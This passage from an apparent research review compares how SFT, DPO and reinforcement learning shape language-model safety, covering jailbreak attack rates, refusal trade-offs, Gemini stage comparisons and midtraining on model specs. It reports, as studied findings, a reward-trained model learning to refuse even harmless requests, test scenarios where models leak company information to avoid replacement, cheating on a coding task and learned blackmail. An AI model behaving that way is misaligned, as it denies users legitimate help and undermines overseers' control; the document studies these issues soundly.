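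TARS had the best balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless questions. The following ASRs compare it with SFT for models trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, counting only responses in which the model finished its reasoning. PAIR is an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request:

| Attack | SFT | TARS |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 17.3% | 7.2% |
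| PAIR | 27.0% | 5.6% |

Under GCG, 31% of TARS responses and 8% of SFT responses had no complete reasoning, so the first row compares somewhat different sets of cases. TARS was also safer among these responses, with an ASR of 16.2% against 21.1% for SFT.

Reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the advantage. Reinforcement learning without reasoning did better than SFT with reasoning under the PAIR attack but worse under GCG. GCG is designed to force a harmful opening, but a reasoning model can still give a safe final answer after producing one.

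#### How the mix of prompts affects each objective

Kim and colleagues trained every version on five mixes, with harmful prompts making up 10% to 90% of each. The effect of the mix depended on the objective. A larger share of harmful prompts made the models trained with reinforcement learning safer but also more likely to refuse, while it had little effect on the safety of the SFT and DPO models.

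The reward explains at least part of this. It scored answers to harmful prompts only on safety, and answers to harmless prompts on helpfulness. Increasing the share of harmful prompts therefore gave safety more weight in the average reward, which changed the objective as well as the data. For SFT, the same change only altered which DeepSeek-R1 responses the model copied. When the researchers used harmful prompts alone, the model trained with reinforcement learning soon learned the shortcut of giving very short responses and refusing even harmless requests.

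#### What the model's own responses add

TARS differs from its SFT comparison in at least three ways: the model writes the responses it trains on, a reward scores them, and training makes the poor ones less likely. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's earlier abilities mainly because the model trains on its own responses, but they did not isolate how this affects resistance to jailbreaks.

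One missing control is to have the model write eight responses to each prompt, keep those with the highest reward and run SFT on them. If this matched TARS, training on well-chosen responses written by the model itself would be enough to explain the advantage, without the reinforcement learning loss. If it did much worse, a likelier explanation would be learning from poor responses or generating new responses throughout training.

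### How well the dataset fits the model

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, also compared SFT with reinforcement learning, and they tried several SFT datasets. This makes it possible to set the size of a data effect beside the size of an objective effect. They trained two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, and measured safety on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, and AIR-Bench, which covers risks named in regulations. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer:

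| Training | DeepSeek model: AttaQ | AIR-Bench | Qwen3: AttaQ | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Preference training on R2D-R1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

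For the DeepSeek model, the choice of SFT dataset changed the AttaQ score by up to 0.39, while replacing SFT with reinforcement learning on the STAR-1 prompts raised it by 0.02. On AIR-Bench, the corresponding changes were 0.34 and 0.07. Scores in the two R2D-R1 rows, which also compare objectives on one dataset, differed by 0 to 0.12.

These numbers suggest that the data mattered more, but only for these particular choices. Without SafeChain, which did nothing for one model and harmed the other, the range would be much smaller. The models were also trained for five passes through STAR-1 but only one through each of the other datasets. Reinforcement learning used a reward model trained on a separate collection of preferences, so some of its gain may come from that additional data.

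Reinforcement learning more clearly helped preserve the model's other abilities. On a set of difficult science questions, the DeepSeek model scored 49.2% before safety training, 47.5% after SFT on STAR-1 and 49.7% after reinforcement learning. Jia and colleagues also measured how uncertain each model was at words such as "wait" and "but", where its reasoning may change direction. Both kinds of training made the model more certain on harmful questions. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning left the uncertainty almost unchanged, while SFT reduced it more, which may mean the SFT model considered fewer approaches.

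#### The same data with a different model

The effect of SFT also depended strongly on the model. STAR-1 raised the average AttaQ score of the DeepSeek model by 0.39, but IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview gained only 0.02. Granite had less room to improve because it was safer to begin with, but this can't fully explain the difference, since the DeepSeek model ended up with the higher score.

Jia and colleagues suggest that the STAR-1 data fits the DeepSeek model better than it fits Granite. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the STAR-1 responses, and the DeepSeek model had already learned from R1's output. To check this, they looked at the 60% of STAR-1 tokens with the lowest probability under each model. The DeepSeek model gave these tokens a higher probability than Granite did.

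This supports the explanation, but two models are not enough to establish it, especially since Granite also has a different architecture. If the explanation is correct, part of SFT's apparent weakness comes from a poor match between the responses and the model. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model writes its own responses, and it made Granite safer than SFT did in most categories. SFT on Granite's own safe responses would show whether a good match alone is enough.

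### Starting models and training settings

Even the same loss on the same data can affect models differently if their earlier training differed. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two versions of a model. In the final part of pretraining, one was trained on ordinary web text and the other on safety text. Both then went through the same SFT, followed by DPO on the same human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.

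The share of harmful requests refused fell by 9.1 points in the first version and 6.8 in the second, a 2.3-point difference that was consistent over three random seeds. Someone who tested only one version would attribute the whole loss of refusals to DPO and its data, although some of it depended on pretraining. With a lower learning rate, the two versions ended up close together after DPO.

The learning rate is a problem for every comparison in this section. Using the same rate for every objective may not be fair, because a rate that suits SFT may be too high or too low for DPO. Kim and colleagues partly addressed this by trying several configurations for SFT and DPO. They also compared whole curves of safety against over-refusal instead of one model per objective, so that an objective couldn't appear safer just because its settings made the model refuse more of everything.

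Small differences between objectives also need to be checked with repeated runs. Nguyen and colleagues tested one of their finished Gemma models twice with the same settings, and its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. This 7-point shift, with no change in the objective, data or weights, is larger than most of the differences between objectives in Vennemeyer and colleagues' averages.

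## Comparing whole training stages

A developer who trains a model in stages can leave one out and see what changes. If the developer saved a checkpoint before that stage, comparing it with the finished model shows what the later training added, without any retraining. Skipping only that stage and running the rest as usual shows how that stage affected the finished model, but requires new training runs.

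Moving from SFT to reinforcement learning changes the loss, the prompts, the source of the responses, the number of updates and the starting model all at once. OLMo 2's refusals weakened between its SFT and DPO checkpoints. Someone who compared only those checkpoints might have blamed the DPO loss, but the damage came largely from the preference pairs.

### Gemini without its later training

In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining and ran SFT on them with Gemini's own data mixture. They compared the results with the production models, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The tests covered:

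- ethical dilemmas from a modified version of Petri, an automated auditing tool, scored for wrong decisions and for signs that the model suspected a test
- a published benchmark called ODCV
- harmful prompts, and harmless prompts that look harmful
- a coding task in which the model could cheat instead of speeding up an algorithm
- 50,000 anonymized prompts from users of Google's AI Studio.

The SFT-only and production models had very similar scores throughout. The team concludes that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, which it had not expected. It doesn't extend the claim to other model families and warns that future versions of Gemini may differ.

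The results on user prompts are the weakest part of the evidence, because the team thinks many of the responses its automated graders flagged were false alarms. False alarms can hide a real difference between models. If 0.1% of one model's responses and 0.3% of another's were bad, and the grader also flagged 2% of good responses, it would flag about 2.1% and 2.3% in total. As the team describes them, none of the tests involves jailbreaks or further fine-tuning, so the results provide little evidence about robustness to either.

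One reader of the post suggested that Google's safety training with reinforcement learning may be weak, in which case removing it would change little even if a better version could do a lot. This reader compared Gemini to Sydney, the erratic early Bing chatbot, and believed that Microsoft had trained Sydney with some reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that the writer Gwern had speculated that Sydney had only had SFT, so the example isn't clear evidence for either side. The first reader also thought that the Petri dilemmas might miss the properties that reinforcement learning changes.

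Others asked how the models behaved before SFT, and whether the SFT data and settings matched those used in production. Without scores for the pretrained models, the comparison can't show how much pretraining and SFT each contributed. One reader also asked what counted as SFT. The term could mean only training on a conventional set of responses from other sources, or it could mean every stage that uses the SFT loss, such as training a model on responses it wrote under a special system prompt.

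That last question matters most here, because an earlier Gemini model that had been through reinforcement learning may have written the SFT responses and passed on some of its safety. The same team's experiments with distilled responses make this plausible.

Those follow-up experiments also show that different parts of one SFT stage can produce different traits, which a comparison of whole stages would attribute only to "SFT". Google DeepMind measured how much negative emotion Gemini 3 Flash expressed when a user kept telling it that it was wrong. Training on OLMo's prompts instead of Gemini's lowered the score, and it hardly mattered which model had written the responses. Blackmail came from the responses, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses to 540 roleplay prompts, out of 10,000, were enough to pass it on.

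### When either stage could do the work

Stopping training after SFT shows only what reinforcement learning adds to a model that has already had SFT. *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, shows how much this can understate the effect of reinforcement learning. Its method trains a model to check its own answer against a safety policy and revise it. Averaged over three jailbreak attacks, the base model responded safely 43.9% of the time, compared with 81.6% after reinforcement learning alone and 90.2% after SFT alone.

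Reinforcement learning alone raised the safety rate by 37.7 points. SFT alone brought the rate to 90.2%, so adding reinforcement learning could raise it by at most another 9.8 points. The study calls both stages indispensable, which is hard to reconcile with that result. SFT had a clearer advantage on one of the attacks, MML-M, where the safety rate was 59.5% with reinforcement learning alone, 90.5% with SFT alone and 97.0% with both. Gemini's SFT and reinforcement learning may overlap in the same way, but it is impossible to tell from the published comparison.

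#### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI had faced the same question with its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a model the text of the company's safety policies:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant policy in the system prompt, have a model reason about it and answer, and then delete the policy from the prompt.
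3. Keep the responses that a reward model with access to the policies rates highly, and run SFT on them.
4. Run reinforcement learning with the same reward model.

In the technical paper on the method, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues compared models that had safety data in SFT only, in reinforcement learning only, in both stages or in neither. The models with safety data in one stage scored between the model with it in both and the model with it in neither, so the safety data in each stage contributed something. This design is cleaner than dropping a stage, because every model went through both kinds of training and only the safety data changed.

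This comparison still doesn't separate the two objectives. The same reward model selects the SFT responses and later scores responses during reinforcement learning, so a model trained only with SFT also learns from its scores. Russo's identity shows that SFT on responses selected by a reward can even produce the same update as the first step of reinforcement learning.

Later work supports the view that the SFT stage matters, though its comparisons are not always clean. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning without a preceding imitation stage left a safety gap of more than 10% at three model sizes. But the researchers had also removed the method's main feature, which lets the model look up safety rules while it reasons. *STAR-1*, which introduced the dataset of the same name, reports that SFT on about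 1,000 examples of reasoning about policies improved safety by an average of 40% across four benchmarks. This training included no reinforcement learning, although DeepSeek-R1, which generated the responses, had been through it.

Neither stage necessarily removes behavior learned earlier. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studies weaker models trained on the safety reasoning of stronger ones and traces some of their remaining unsafe behavior to the base model.

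### A stage that does little, and an objective that can do a lot

A training stage may have a small effect because its data contains no signal that the objective can use. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) showed this for the positions that models take on contested topics. Although these positions are not refusals, the experiment separates a stage from its objective better than most safety studies do.

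They ran SFT on four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using either WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations, or Alpaca. They then trained the models further with PPO, DPO or SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and requires a fixed margin between the two responses. At many points during training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

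SFT shifted answers early in training, toward the stances in the data. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, where 72% of the relevant responses were neutral, raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca raised that probability by only 1 point, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

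Preference training on two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, changed much less, and Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it rarely alters the values that SFT has set. But in their UltraFeedback results, support on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO, compared with 1 point with DPO. The PPO and SimPO increases were larger than the 15-point shift on immigration from SFT on Alpaca.

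They suspected that the datasets were responsible for the generally small changes, because the chosen and rejected responses mostly took similar positions and differed in style. To test this, they had a larger model write a supportive and an opposed response to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supportive response was the chosen one, the small Llama's support on immigration changed as follows:

| Objective | Change in support |
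|---|---|
| PPO | 0 points |
| SimPO | +15 points |
| DPO | +53 points |

All three runs used the same preference data, so the choice of method made a large difference once the pairs disagreed about the topic. PPO's result also depends on its settings, because a weaker penalty for diverging from the SFT model allowed larger changes. Only removing the preference stage from the ordinary pipeline would have shown a small effect, and researchers might have concluded that the objective hardly matters. Bhatia and colleagues cite the Gemini comparison as a sign that their finding about SFT extends to safety. If it does, the same caution about the objective applies to Gemini.

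### Earlier training changes what the same examples teach

The effect of a fine-tuning example also depends on the stages before it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on synthetic documents about its model spec, a description of intended behavior such as Claude's constitution.

Their simplest experiment used conversations in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. They wrote two specs, one explaining these preferences by a concern for affordability and the other by a liking for American culture. They trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each spec, then ran identical SFT on both copies with the cheese conversations. The affordability model preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while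 the American-culture model took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

Both models were trained on the same examples with the same loss, so the documents must explain why they generalized differently. An influence score might correctly show that a conversation about Brie made the first model favor cheap furniture. But this effect also depends on the documents, since the same conversation would have promoted something else in the second model.

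#### The effect on agentic misalignment

Li and colleagues then tested the method on agentic misalignment, using scenarios in which the model could, for example, leak company information to avoid being replaced. The fine-tuning data consisted of short conversations without tools. The spec addressed self-preservation directly, so the documents were closer to the test than the conversations were.

Combining the documents with fine-tuning lowered the misalignment rate from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, fine-tuning on responses that included reasoning, as in the SFT stage of deliberative alignment, lowered the rates to 48% and 14%. According to the blog post, neither stage alone came close to the combination. That fits Qwen2.5 better than Qwen3, for which fine-tuning with reasoning achieved most of the improvement.

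When two stages reinforce each other like this, there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose either stage alone would have lowered Qwen2.5's rate from 68% to 45%. Each stage would then lower the rate by 23 points without the other and by 40 points with it. If we credited each stage with the improvement lost by removing it, the two would receive 80 points in total for an improvement of 63. In *Think-Reflect-Revise*, by contrast, each stage compensates for the loss of the other, so this method gives both too little credit.

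The documents' measured effect also depends on the amount of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed only about a fortieth as many examples to reach a similar misalignment rate. But for Qwen3, fine-tuning on a large number of examples with reasoning brought the rate close to zero with or without the documents. The same documents would therefore appear to matter a lot in a small experiment and hardly at all in a large one. These scaling results come from one training seed, and when models trained with and without the documents both score near zero, the test can't show any difference that remains between them.

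Another experiment varied the spec but kept the amount of training text equal. All versions had the same five rules. One added explanations of the values behind the rules, and another added detailed subrules of about the same length. Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with the subrules, and 2% with the explanations. The fine-tuning data apparently also differed between specs, so the result shows that the content mattered but not which training stage produced the effect.

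#### Whether early effects last

Later training may weaken the effects of early training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that the way pretraining text depicted AI affected how well the model behaved, and that later training reduced this effect but did not remove it. The Claude versions that were better aligned at the start of reinforcement learning also stayed better aligned than the others. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that earlier research had not tested whether such effects survive the reasoning training used for frontier models.

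### Estimating a stage's effect without retraining

Skipping pretraining or a long reinforcement learning run and repeating everything after it is usually too expensive. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, propose a way to estimate the result from a record of the original run. They define the effect of a stage $S$ on a behavior $f$ as

$$\tau_S = f(\theta_K) - f(\theta_K^{-S})$$

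Here $\theta_K$ are the parameters after all $K$ updates, and $\theta_K^{-S}$ are the parameters that training would have reached without the updates in $S$ but with all the others.

Like the attribution methods that follow the path of training, the estimate carries the change from each update $t$ in the stage forward through every later one. Leaving out momentum and weight decay, which the full method includes, the difference $w$ between the two runs develops as

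$$w_{t+1} = -\eta_t\, g_t, \qquad w_{k+1} \approx (I - \eta_k H_k)\, w_k$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at update $t$, $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at update $k$ and $H_k$ is the curvature of the loss on that update's batch. The last step adds up the differences that remain at the end and converts them into a change in behavior:

$$\hat{\tau}_S = \nabla f(\theta_K)^\top \sum_{t \in S} w_{K,t}$$

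In a model with one parameter, a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each later update keeps 90% of the difference a training stage made. If the stage moved the parameter by 2, about 12% of that change, or 0.24, would remain after 20 updates. Where the curvature is negative, the difference grows instead.

The estimate is least reliable for large, early stages. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on its error that rises with the square of the total size of the stage's updates and exponentially with the number of updates that follow. The bound is highest for pretraining, which has the largest total updates and the most updates after it.

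Zhang and colleagues tested the method on classifiers by retraining without one of three stages and comparing the results with the method's estimates. The correlations were 0.86, 0.98 and 0.97 for a Gemma 3 model trained to detect toxic comments, and 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84 for a network that classified photographs of faces. The stages differed in their data but not their loss, so it is unknown how well the method would work for SFT followed by DPO or reinforcement learning. The method also requires a complete record of training, and they leave open whether it can scale to large models.

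For reinforcement learning, the estimate would also miss the sampling effect, because it uses an $H_k$ calculated from the original run's batches. That effect could be large if the model first learns to refuse during SFT.

A high score for a stage may also reflect little more than the size of its updates, as Nautiyal found for single steps of reinforcement learning. Late in training in the same experiments, a response's fluency was at least as good a predictor of the planted behavior as the gradient methods were. A stage score would need similar controls before it could count as evidence about safety.
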